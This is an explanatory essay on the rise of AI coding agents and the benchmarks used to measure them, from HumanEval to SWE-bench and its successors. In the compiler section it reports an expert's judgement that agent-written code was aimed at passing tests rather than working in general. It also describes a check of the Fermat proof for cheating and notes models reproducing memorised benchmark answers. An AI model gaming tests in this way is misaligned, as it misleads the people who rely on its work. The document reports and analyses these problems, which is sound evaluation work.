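# How quickly language models made software tasks trivial from 2022 to 2025, and what the trend implies for forecasting

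## What it means for a software task to become trivial

Between 2022 and 2025, language models went from finishing a programmer's current line of code to completing whole programming jobs that take a skilled person hours. AI forecasters rely heavily on this period, partly because programming leaves an unusually good record, since anyone can run a piece of code and see whether it works. How fast the change looks depends on what counts as a model "doing" a task. A task is trivial when a person can give it to a model in a short request and expect a usable result after brief checking. This standard is stricter than whether a model can do the task at all, which may be true long before the task is trivial.

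### How a language model writes code

A language model is a program that takes a text and produces a plausible continuation of it. It works in tokens, short pieces of text that the software stores as whole numbers. Bolin (2026), an engineer at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes the cycle in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The software turns the user's request into tokens, the model produces new tokens a few at a time, and the software turns those back into text. If the text is a program, nothing in this cycle runs it, so the model can make a mistake in line three and carry on to line forty.

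Language models learn to program from existing code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) took a general language model from OpenAI and trained it further on 159 gigabytes of Python code to make Codex. The code came from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. A version of Codex went into GitHub Copilot, the first widely used coding assistant built on a language model.

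To test Codex, Chen and colleagues wrote 164 small problems by hand. Each problem gives the opening of a function (a self-contained piece of a program) and a description of what it should do, and the model has to write the rest. Short tests then run the completed function on known inputs and check the outputs. The problem set, called HumanEval, is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Before this, researchers usually scored a model's code by how closely its text resembled a reference solution. Chen and colleagues showed that this method fails because wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

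### From suggesting text to acting on it

When a model only suggests text, a person has to paste the code into a file, run it, read the error message and go back for another suggestion. An agent does these steps itself, because it is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it edit files, run code and act on the results. People argued for years over what "agent" meant. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, recalls collecting 211 definitions on Twitter before settling on one close to this.

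In the loop Bolin describes, each run of the model produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the output is a tool request, the surrounding software carries out the command, adds the result to the end of the text so far, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user with no further tool request. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual for its coding agent, gives the example of a user who asks for a fix to some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

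The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools and manages the loop (both companies call it a "harness"). A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. An agent that makes hundreds of tool requests can reach that limit, so the scaffold has to replace the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic's manual, detailed instructions from early on may get lost when this happens. This makes a long job harder than a series of short ones, even for the same model.

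### Four stages

Suppose someone wants a script that collects rents from a property website and charts them by district. Each step is easy for a programmer but takes time. The programmer would study how the site lays out its pages, write code to download them, pick out the rent and district from each listing, decide how to handle listings without a price, and draw the chart.

**A model sometimes succeeds.** Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with a hundred attempts at each, where one correct program was enough to count as solving a problem. Repeated attempts explain most of the gap. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Chen and colleagues show three sample problems on which a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten attempts at the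 second give an 84% chance of at least one correct program, while a hundred attempts at the third give only a 39% chance.

Someone still has to find the correct program among the attempts. A version of Codex with extra training on correct functions scored 77.5% when tests were used to choose from a hundred attempts at each problem. Choosing the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability gave a score of only 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% from a single attempt. The person who wants the rent chart has no ready-made tests, so sorting through ten candidate scripts, one of them probably right, may well be more trouble than writing the script by hand.

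**A model usually succeeds.** This comes later than one might expect for a script with several parts, because the errors compound. If downloading, extracting, cleaning and charting each work nine times in ten, the whole script works about two times in three. Codex had particular trouble with descriptions that chained many operations together. Agents help when a script crashes, because they can read the error message and try again. They help much less with errors that produce no message, such as when a script skips every second page of listings but still runs and draws a plausible chart.

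**A person can delegate the task with brief checking.** At this point the task is trivial. The person types a sentence or two, looks at the chart and compares a handful of rents with the website. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a smaller example, in which an agent asked to add a "like" button to a web page reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result. Whether a task has reached this stage depends on the model's success rate, how long a mistake takes to spot and how much harm a missed mistake would do. A chart for a person's own flat hunt can therefore reach this stage well before the same chart for a court case.

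When Anthropic surveyed its own staff in August 2025, engineers said they tended to delegate work that was easy to check, low-stakes or boring. Most used Claude frequently, yet said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. That range probably understates how much had become trivial, because the survey contrasted active supervision with handing off tasks that need no verification, and a trivial task still gets a brief check. The range also reflects the tools of mid-2025, at a company with a strong incentive to use them well.

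*One in five workers delegate work to AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that workers in general, not just programmers, used 66% of AI outputs as they were or with minor revisions. Epoch AI cautions that the amount of editing doesn't directly measure quality. Some workers presumably accepted outputs without checking them carefully.

**People no longer think of it as work.** Someone asks for the rent chart halfway through a conversation about where to live, without putting it on a to-do list or estimating how long it will take. There is some sign of this in the Anthropic survey, where 27% of the work that staff did with Claude's help consisted of tasks they would not otherwise have done, such as making interactive data dashboards. Such tasks make time saved hard to measure, because staff would have spent no time on them without the model.

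On tasks this easy, better models also stop making a visible difference. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the strongest model that Anthropic offers the general public and judged that, for most everyday purposes, it would not be appreciably better than the company's cheaper Opus 5.5. Anthropic itself recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding. Someone who makes only requests like these could sincerely report that progress had stopped.

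### The tools, 2022 to 2025

GitHub opened Copilot to all individual programmers in June 2022, after a year of limited testing. SiliconANGLE's *GitHub’s AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers* (2022) described it as suggesting the next line as the programmer typed, and sometimes a complete function. Less than three years later, a programmer could type a request at the command line and leave an agent to work through the project.

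| Date | Kind of tool | Early example | What the person still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Code completion | GitHub Copilot | Wrote the program, accepting or rejecting suggestions line by line |
| November 2022 | Chat | ChatGPT | Described the program, copied the answer, ran it, pasted the errors back |
| March 2023 | GPT-4-class models | GPT-4 | The same, with fewer rounds of correction and longer programs |
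| September 2024 | Reasoning models | OpenAI's o1 | The same, on harder problems |
| February 2025 | Command-line agents | Claude Code | Stated the goal, approved actions, checked the result |

The dates mark when each kind of tool became available to the public, and the kinds overlap. Claude Code was released on the same day as Anthropic's first reasoning model (Willison, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*), and OpenAI's command-line agent followed in April 2025. In November 2026, Copilot added GPT-6.2 Astra, a model for agentic coding. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can carry out loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of other agents.

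### Tasks a program can check, and tasks a person can time

The reasoning models in the table owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires verifiable tasks, where a program can check automatically whether an attempt succeeded. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that it must be possible to restart the task, attempt it many times, and reward each attempt without a human judge. Much of programming meets these conditions because code either passes its tests or fails them.

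Karpathy also claims that the more verifiable a task is, the more readily it can be automated, and that this explains why models can be brilliant at one task and poor at a similar one. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* largely agrees, but identifies a weak point in the claim, which is that checking may turn out to be harder than training the models. The rent script shows the difficulty on a small scale. A program can easily confirm that the script runs and outputs a column of rents. But to confirm that the rents are complete, it would need a correct list to compare them with, and producing that list is the task itself.

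Benchmark designers like verifiable tasks for the same reason that model trainers do. Scores can therefore rise fastest on the kind of work that models have practised most. Models may improve more slowly at work that only a person can judge, and a benchmark made of verifiable tasks would not show this.

A benchmark score also doesn't measure how big the tasks are. Researchers measure that by human completion time, which is how long a skilled person without prior context takes to finish the task. If a competent programmer who has never seen the property website needs two hours to write the rent script, its human completion time is two hours, even if an agent writes it in four minutes. Someone with prior context, such as the programmer who maintains the website, might need only twenty minutes, because a newcomer spends most of the two hours working out how the pages fit together.

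### What each kind of evidence can answer

Programmers' own accounts are the best source on which tasks stopped feeling like work, and roughly when. But these programmers are not a random sample, and they tend to write about the cases that surprised them. Benchmarks are narrower but much more reliable, measuring how often a given model completes particular tasks. These completion rates cover the first two stages but provide little evidence about the third.

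Measuring tasks by how long they take people lets researchers compare models across years, even though the benchmarks kept changing. They use these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task at which they predict it will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. Even an 80% success rate may be too low for a person to hand over a task and only glance at the result.

Experiments that time programmers with and without the tools can show whether the tools save time once writing the request, waiting, checking the answer and repairing it are counted. Tests on real projects can also show whether the people responsible for the code would accept the model's work. For the last stage, records of use are probably the most useful evidence, because they include requests that nobody would think to mention in an interview.

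## Programmers' accounts of work that shrank from days to minutes

Simon Willison, who created the data tool Datasette, has published dated notes on working with language models since the first months of ChatGPT. They record what seemed impressive at the time, without hindsight. In March 2023, Willison was most excited that AI let him be more ambitious with his projects. Governor's *The Great Flowering* quotes him as crediting ChatGPT and Copilot with saving an enormous amount of time.

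That September Willison was delighted by a 24-line script by Dave Hulbert that was effectively a minimal agent. Its only safeguard was a three-second pause before each command, which gave the user time to cancel by pressing Ctrl+C.

By the end of 2024, building an app from a prompt had become so ordinary that Willison (2024) called it a commodity in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, though agents still hadn't really arrived. During 2025, Willison changed his favourite exercise for judging models from building a small useful app through prompting alone to spending a whole day on real production code without making any edits by hand.

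### The winter of 2025

Even so, Willison didn't use Claude Code every day for most of that year. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) recalls that he had to correct it so often that it wasn't clearly faster than doing the work himself. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, was the first model he had used with Claude Code that generally got things right by default. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, a talk he gave two months before that retrospective, he described the November 2025 models as incremental improvements that happened to cross a line, from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use.

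Andrej Karpathy changed his mind at about the same time, and more publicly. In October 2025 he said AI agents "just don't work", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In November he still did about 80% of his coding by hand and 20% with agents, but by December the proportions had reversed. The Decoder also reports his caveats that the models made subtle conceptual mistakes, acted on wrong assumptions without asking, and overcomplicated their solutions. In February 2026 he wrote, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

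Two experienced programmers reversed their habits within weeks of each other, so something real has probably changed, but their accounts aren't entirely independent. Willison mentions that many people spent the December holidays tinkering with the new tools, so the change may seem sudden partly because programmers finally had two free weeks to try them. The newsletter writer addyo, in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, also suspects that Karpathy's shift applies more to new or personal projects than to existing software. And the share of coding that Karpathy hands to agents doesn't show how much time he saves. He could hand over 80% of it and finish twice as fast, ten times as fast, or no faster.

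### A year's work in an hour

Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, wrote on 3 January 2026 that her colleagues had been trying since the previous year to build a distributed agent orchestrator, a system that coordinates many AI agents. She said she described the problem to Claude Code in three paragraphs, without confidential details, and in an hour it generated what they had built. She added that the result wasn't perfect and that she was still working on it (quoted in Willison, 2026). Google competes with Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, so her praise is more credible than the same words from an Anthropic employee.

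Dogan clarified a day later that Google had built several versions of the system over the year, each with tradeoffs and none clearly the best. She had prompted Claude Code with the best ideas that survived, and it produced a "toy version" that was a useful starting point but not fit for production. The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026) includes this clarification above the original article.

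Google's engineers had spent the year finding out which designs worked and also, as Dogan's first post suggests, failing to agree. The hour did not include that design work, so it should be compared with the time Dogan would have needed to write the toy version by hand from the same ideas. She gives no figure. I would expect days or weeks for a system of this kind, which would still leave a large saving.

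Dogan wrote that learning what to build still takes years, but that it is now "totally trivial" to take that knowledge and build the thing again. By her account, the tools could handle single lines in 2022, whole sections in 2023, simple apps across several files in 2024, and entire codebases in 2025. In 2023, she had thought entire codebases were five years away.

### A compiler in two weeks

A compiler translates the text of a program into instructions that a processor can run. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write one for the C language without internet access. In two weeks, and at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced 100,000 lines of code. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the result could compile Linux for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

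Carlini never timed a human doing the same job, and says only that the bill was a fraction of what writing the compiler himself would have cost. He doesn't report his own hours either, though he put most of his effort into the tests and feedback that kept the agents on track. When the agents tried to compile Linux, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established C compiler, compile most of the files while the agents' compiler handled the rest, so that a failure could be traced to particular files. Few programming projects have a working reference like GCC to check against.

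Carlini reports that the compiled programs ran less efficiently than GCC's did with all optimisations switched off. The agents also couldn't write one component that Linux needs to start on common PC processors. Their version was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. When Carlini tried to have such problems fixed, the fixes frequently broke something else.

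Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, read the compiler's code and its history for *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He compared it to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project and found nothing novel in it. He thought several design choices were aimed at passing the tests rather than handling C programs in general. He still called it a milestone because the agents had kept a large system coherent rather than writing isolated functions.

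The results from older models may be the most useful part of Carlini's account. He had given each model in the Claude 4 series the same project, which makes the differences between them much easier to see than a single success would. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Its successor, Opus 4.6, produced one that could compile Linux.

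### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it as code so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians expected formalising Wiles's proof in the language Lean to take years, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year, £1 million grant to work on it.

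Dozens of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem between 7 and 17 August 2026, writing 13 million lines of Lean, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. People gave them the one-line statement of the theorem, remarks on priorities and some encouragement, but no mathematics. The agents still drew heavily on earlier human work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that they followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument, took the opening step from the plan for Buzzard's project, and adapted 106 files from that project and one other.

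The 11 days also seem to exclude earlier failed attempts, in which the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the team moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which. The count starts with the run on that platform, although the failed attempts supplied about 7% of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate.

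This result was checked far more thoroughly than the others. Lean accepted the proof, and so did two independent checking programs. Buzzard also compiled it himself. To look for cheating, he had an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, then inspected the hundred or so flagged lines, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The same article puts the cost of the agents' output at about $300,000 at list prices, though Anthropic would have paid less to run its own model.

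In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, Buzzard explains that his grant also commits him to contributing to Lean's shared mathematics library and writing a guide to the modern proof for human readers. The agents did neither, so he still has work to do. But they proved the whole theorem, while he had promised only to reduce it to results known in the 1980s.

By November, Anthropic was reporting that Fable 5.2 had produced a proof in 30 hours (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*), about a ninth of the August time. The newer model presumably accounts for part of the difference, but going second must have helped too, if only because Anthropic's staff already knew which way of organising the agents worked.

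### When the result falls short

Andrew Hall, a professor at Stanford's business school, asked Claude Code in 2026 to update a paper on voting by mail that he had published five years earlier. With little prompting, it gathered new data, ran the analysis, made the figures and drafted a new paper. Hall then hired a graduate student to audit all of it by hand, which is unusual. The student found that the agent had missed some of the data and miscoded some of the rest. Without the audit, Hall's account would have made the agent sound more capable than it was. He told Axios, for *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, that the agent had done a lot right but needed close supervision by someone at PhD level.

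Software can also work as requested and still be no good. In August 2026 Willison had Fable 5 build a game about a raccoon heist, which looked like a game but "played really poorly". Another model's version was better but grew dull after 90 seconds. In October Willison told Opus 5.5 to make a separate strategy game a lot more fun, left it to test and rebalance the game for 12 hours, and found the result deeply entertaining the next day. No automatic test would have shown that the first game played poorly or that the strategy game had become fun.

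### Two weeks to 30 minutes at Virgin Atlantic

Companies tell similar stories with fewer details. Engineers at the airline Virgin Atlantic use OpenAI's coding agent to refactor legacy code (reorganise it without changing what it does) "in 30 minutes instead of two weeks", according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026). OpenAI doesn't say how much code or how many jobs this involved, how anyone checked that the program still behaved as before, or whether the two weeks were measured or estimated.

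The size of the saving depends heavily on these omitted details. If two weeks means 80 hours of one engineer's work, 30 minutes is 160 times faster. If the engineer also spends two days reviewing the new code, the total is 16.5 hours and the gain is slightly under fivefold. If the original job took six hours plus a long wait for approval, the agent saved five and a half hours of work.

Anthropic made a comparable claim in a November 2026 video for prospective shareholders, which Willison excerpted. The company said that moving Claude to a new family of chips used to take dozens of engineers months, but that its Mythos model got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. This was the fourth chip family Anthropic had adopted, so there were three earlier versions to learn from. "Running" could mean anything from producing a first correct answer to serving customers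 at full speed.

### Why these stories mislead

Suppose 10,000 programmers each give an agent a job that would normally take a week, and for 1% of them it works within an hour. That produces a hundred true and astonishing stories. If it worked for half of them there would be 5,000, but a reader who sees five of these stories can't tell which success rate produced them. Successes probably also get more attention than failures. Dogan's first post drew 5.4 million views within hours, according to PPC Land's *Google engineer's Claude Code confession rattles engineering teams* (2026), and it is hard to imagine a post about an agent failing at the same job drawing half as many. Hall's case suggests a worse problem, which is that some reported successes are failures that nobody has audited.

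The showcase projects were also easier because someone had already solved the problem. Dogan knew which designs had survived, C compilers have existed for decades, and Wiles had proved Fermat's theorem. Lattner argues that current systems excel at assembling known techniques when success is easy to measure, and do poorly when it isn't. This is a serious objection to treating the stories as evidence about invention, but a weaker one to treating them as evidence about ordinary programming, where a lot of the work is rewriting or moving things that already exist.

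Some accounts also compare a prototype with a finished product. Dogan's toy version took an hour, while her colleagues spent their year on versions that Google might use. The Fermat proof is complete and correct, but Lean's shared library wouldn't accept it in its current form. The Next Web reports that the library's volunteers also had around 3,000 proposed changes waiting, so producing code faster wouldn't by itself get more of it into use.

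The "before" figure in these accounts is often a guess. Timed experiments have found that programmers misjudge how much AI speeds them up even on work they have just finished. Their guesses about work they never did by hand are unlikely to be better.

### What the stories are good for

Still, these accounts capture details that a score would miss. Willison regarded the models of November 2025 as incremental improvements, yet they changed how he worked. A modest gain in reliability can matter a lot if it means a tool now saves more time than it takes to check. The accounts also show where people put their effort. Carlini put his into tests, and the Fermat team put theirs into a way to coordinate dozens of agents.

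These accounts would be much better evidence if, before starting, programmers recorded the task, an estimate of how long it would take by hand, and any existing design, tests or code the model could draw on. Afterwards they would add the model and scaffold, the cost, every failed attempt, and the hours people spent on prompting, checking and repair. Someone else would inspect the result, and the programmer would report a few months later whether it was still in use. Ideally, programmers would do this for every job they gave to an agent in a given month, including the boring ones.

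| Job | Basis for the time without a model | Time with a model | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent orchestrator | A team's year, spent on several versions | About an hour | Dogan's own judgement |
| C compiler | None, only an impression of the cost | Two weeks | Test suites, then an outside expert |
| Fermat proof | A five-year grant with wider aims | 11 days | Proof checkers, then an outside expert |
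| Vote-by-mail paper | None | None | A graduate student's audit |
| Virgin Atlantic refactoring | "Two weeks", unexplained | 30 minutes | None reported |

The table has no column for the hours that people spent alongside the model, because none of the five accounts gives that number.

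## Scores on fixed programming tests

Benchmarks avoid the main weakness of these stories because every model attempts the same tasks and failures count too. Two benchmarks cover most of the period. HumanEval tests whether a model can write a short function, and SWE-bench tests whether it can fix a reported problem in a large existing project. In about three years, each went from too hard to too easy to be useful for comparing the best models.

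### HumanEval, 2021 to 2024

The 164 problems in HumanEval resemble easy interview questions. One asks for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd ones in even positions, and Codex solved it in 17% of attempts. Chen and colleagues wrote an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and a program has to pass every test for its problem to count as correct.

Researchers report the results as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Calculating it from 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ requires the model's true success rate p on each problem, which nobody knows. Chen and colleagues therefore generated n = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the number c that passed, and calculated how often a random selection of k attempts would include a correct one:

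pass@k = average over all problems of [1 − (n − c choose k) ÷ (n choose k)]

Here "n choose k" is the number of ways to pick k attempts from n, and "n − c choose k" is the number of ways to pick k that all fail. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem and one passes. Six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain only failures, so pass@2 is 40%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the simpler formula gives 36%, which is too low because that formula allows the same failed attempt to come up twice. Pass@1 is the share of attempts that pass.

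GPT-3, the general model behind Codex, had a pass@1 of zero, and Codex's score of 28.8% was reported in July 2021. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists 47.0% for code-davinci-002, a 2022 successor to Codex, and 69.5% for a version of Meta's Code Llama that the start-up Phind released in August 2023. In June 2024 Anthropic reported 92.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that level, a two-point lead over a rival is about three problems, which could easily be luck. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that the best models score so high that it no longer separates them.

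Code-davinci-002, a 2022 model, solved 92.1% of HumanEval problems when given a hundred attempts at each. So most of the rise in pass@1 over the next two years probably came from models becoming more reliable on problems that a 2022 model could already solve occasionally.

Some of the rise in scores may also come from memorization. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many existing ones, but they then published the new problems on GitHub, where later models could have seen them in training.

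### One SWE-bench task

A HumanEval problem needs only a few lines of code and no knowledge of anything outside the function. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* to test work closer to a programmer's job. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular Python projects and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass. That left 2,294 tasks.

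In each task, the model gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It must produce a patch, a file listing the lines to change. The projects average 438,000 lines, and the human fixes change about 33 lines on average, so finding the right place is a large part of the work.

One task comes from Sphinx, a tool that generates documentation from code. A user reported that Sphinx formatted the "Other Parameters" section wrongly when a certain setting was on. Jimenez and colleagues gave this issue to SWE-Llama, a model they had trained for such repairs, along with the full file that needed changing. The model edited the right function, but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The human fix checks the setting first, as a neighbouring function already did.

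Someone who had read only the bug report might well have accepted the model's patch. But the patch failed one of the project's tests, which generates documentation with the setting off, so the task counted as unsolved. A typical task has about 50 tests like this, which check that a fix hasn't broken something else.

### From 2% to 95.5%

Claude 2, the best model in the original paper, solved 1.96% of the tasks. This understates its programming ability because the models had no tools. A simple search program chose which files to show them. With a limit of 27,000 tokens, it missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks. Given the right files, Claude 2 solved 4.8%. The models also struggled with the patch format, and only 43% of Claude 2's patches could be applied to the code.

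Some SWE-bench tasks were unfair to any model because their descriptions were vague or their tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks screened for these problems. Experienced engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three people checking each one. The subset became the standard measure of coding ability for the next year and a half.

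The table combines the results of Jimenez and colleagues with scores that AI companies reported for their own models. CodingFleet, a software vendor, includes most of the Verified scores up to 2025 in its list of Claude's results, and R&D World (2026) includes those for 2026 in a table.

| Model | Released | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | SWE-bench | 1.96% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Early 2024 | SWE-bench | 3.79% |
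| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Verified | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | Verified | 49.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Verified | 62.3% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Verified | 74.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Verified | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Verified | 88.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Verified | 95.5% |

The change of method contributed a lot to the rise from 3.79% to 33.4% in a few months. Verified had dropped many of the unfair tasks, and the later models worked as agents that could search the project themselves. The scaffold continued to affect scores after that. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that scores improved significantly in February 2026, when the group upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits and reran key models.

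### Leaked answers and faulty tests

That same month, OpenAI gave up on the benchmark it had created. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, the company selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

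The tests often required something the model had no way to know. In one task, which involves a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three bugs.

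The answers had also leaked into training data, because SWE-bench tasks come from public projects and AI companies train their models on public code. To test for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task, trying different approaches over 15 turns. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of both the issue and the fix word for word when given only a task's ID. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code, and GPT-5.2 gave the fix when shown only a fragment of an issue.

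It is hard to say how many points this added. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning mentioned the release that introduced a parameter the task required but did not describe. Those tasks account for about six percentage points, as much as the best score had gained in the previous six months, but some of the solutions may have been good guesses. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues compared scores on older and newer tasks and found little difference for most models, but the scores were below 5%, which left little room for a difference.

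Later scores are hard to reconcile with this many faulty tasks. A fault rate of 59.4% among the 138 tasks would mean 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else and none of those would score about 84%. Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so it must have passed at least about 60 of the faulty tasks. It may have memorized the answers, or become good at guessing what a project's maintainers would call a function. The engineers may also have been too strict, since Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% for the whole benchmark.

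Although OpenAI had a commercial reason to retire a test on which Anthropic held the record, OpenAI's examples are specific enough for anyone to check, and they implicate its own model. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". When it runs the test, it cuts off network access and deletes the later history of each project so an agent can't look up the human fix.

### The tests in use in late 2026

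OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, after finding that its leaks were fewer and milder and that no model tested could reproduce a complete fix from memory. Four months later, the best score on it had reached 80.3%.

Newer tests change what counts as success. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, builds on an earlier version in which maintainers of open-source projects wrote criteria for code they would accept. These criteria matter because maintainers reject many patches that pass all the tests. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other solutions earn a weighted score, so a score of 49% does not mean that the model solved 49% of the tasks.

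Cognition also ran the same models on the previous version of the test, 1.1, where six leading models scored between 47% and 55%. On version 2.0, where the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code, the same six scored between 24% and 46%. Gemini 4 Argon dropped from 47.5% to 26.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 54.6% to 45.5%. The older test had obscured a large difference between these two models, even though neither scored close to 100% on it.

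Keeping the code private is another way to prevent leaks. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses ten tasks from codebases that the company licensed from businesses. The tasks involve work such as billing and tax calculations. With so few tasks, one unusual task can move a score by ten points.

Even in independent tests, a model's score can depend on how refused tasks are counted. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Fable 5.1 refuses some tasks that touch on biology or hacking, and Vals AI let other Claude models take over those tasks. Counting them as failures lowers the score to 79.0%.

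The next table gives the highest reported scores on these tests and two others. One of the two is an index in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on which GPT-6 Astra scored three points below the leader.

| Test | Highest score | Model | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | Mythos 5 | June 2026 | R&D World |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | Mythos 5 | June 2026 | R&D World |
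| Coding Agent Index | 70 | Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Anthropic |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Anthropic |
| Real-SWE | 38.8% | Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Specific Labs |

### Why a percentage gives no rate of progress

Subtracting the previous year's score from a score in that table gives a poor measure of how fast models improved, because gains of the same size can differ in importance. A model that goes from 10% to 15% solves 50% more tasks but still fails most of them. The same five-point gain from 90% to 95% halves the failures, which matters far more to someone deciding whether to let a model do a task unsupervised.

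Each test also covers a narrow band of difficulty. GPT-3 scored zero on HumanEval, so the test couldn't have separated it from a much weaker model, and by 2024 it couldn't separate the strongest models either. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes the same pattern in MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Its scores levelled off around 90%, partly because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Researchers then move to a harder test, and there is no obvious way to convert scores on the old test to scores on the new one.

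### Joining the tests together

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to work out that exchange rate. It is a single score that Epoch AI computes for each model by combining many benchmarks, 41 of them in the current version. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve:

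score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α measures how quickly scores rise as ability increases, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks.

If an easy benchmark has difficulty 1, a hard one has difficulty 3, and both have a slope of 2, three models of increasing ability would score as follows.

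| Model's ability | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% |

The two steps in ability are the same size, but progress appears to have almost stopped on the easy benchmark and to have sped up sharply on the hard one.

The formula reverses the apparent trend on SWE-bench Verified. Claude's score rose by 15.6 points between June and October 2024 and by 14.6 points between November 2025 and June 2026, so the monthly gain fell from nearly four points to just over two. But if we use the formula to convert scores to ability, the later gain is about two and a half times as large as the earlier one, which makes monthly progress roughly 50% faster. Given the leaked answers, this is weak evidence that progress sped up, and the smaller monthly point gain is no better evidence that it slowed.

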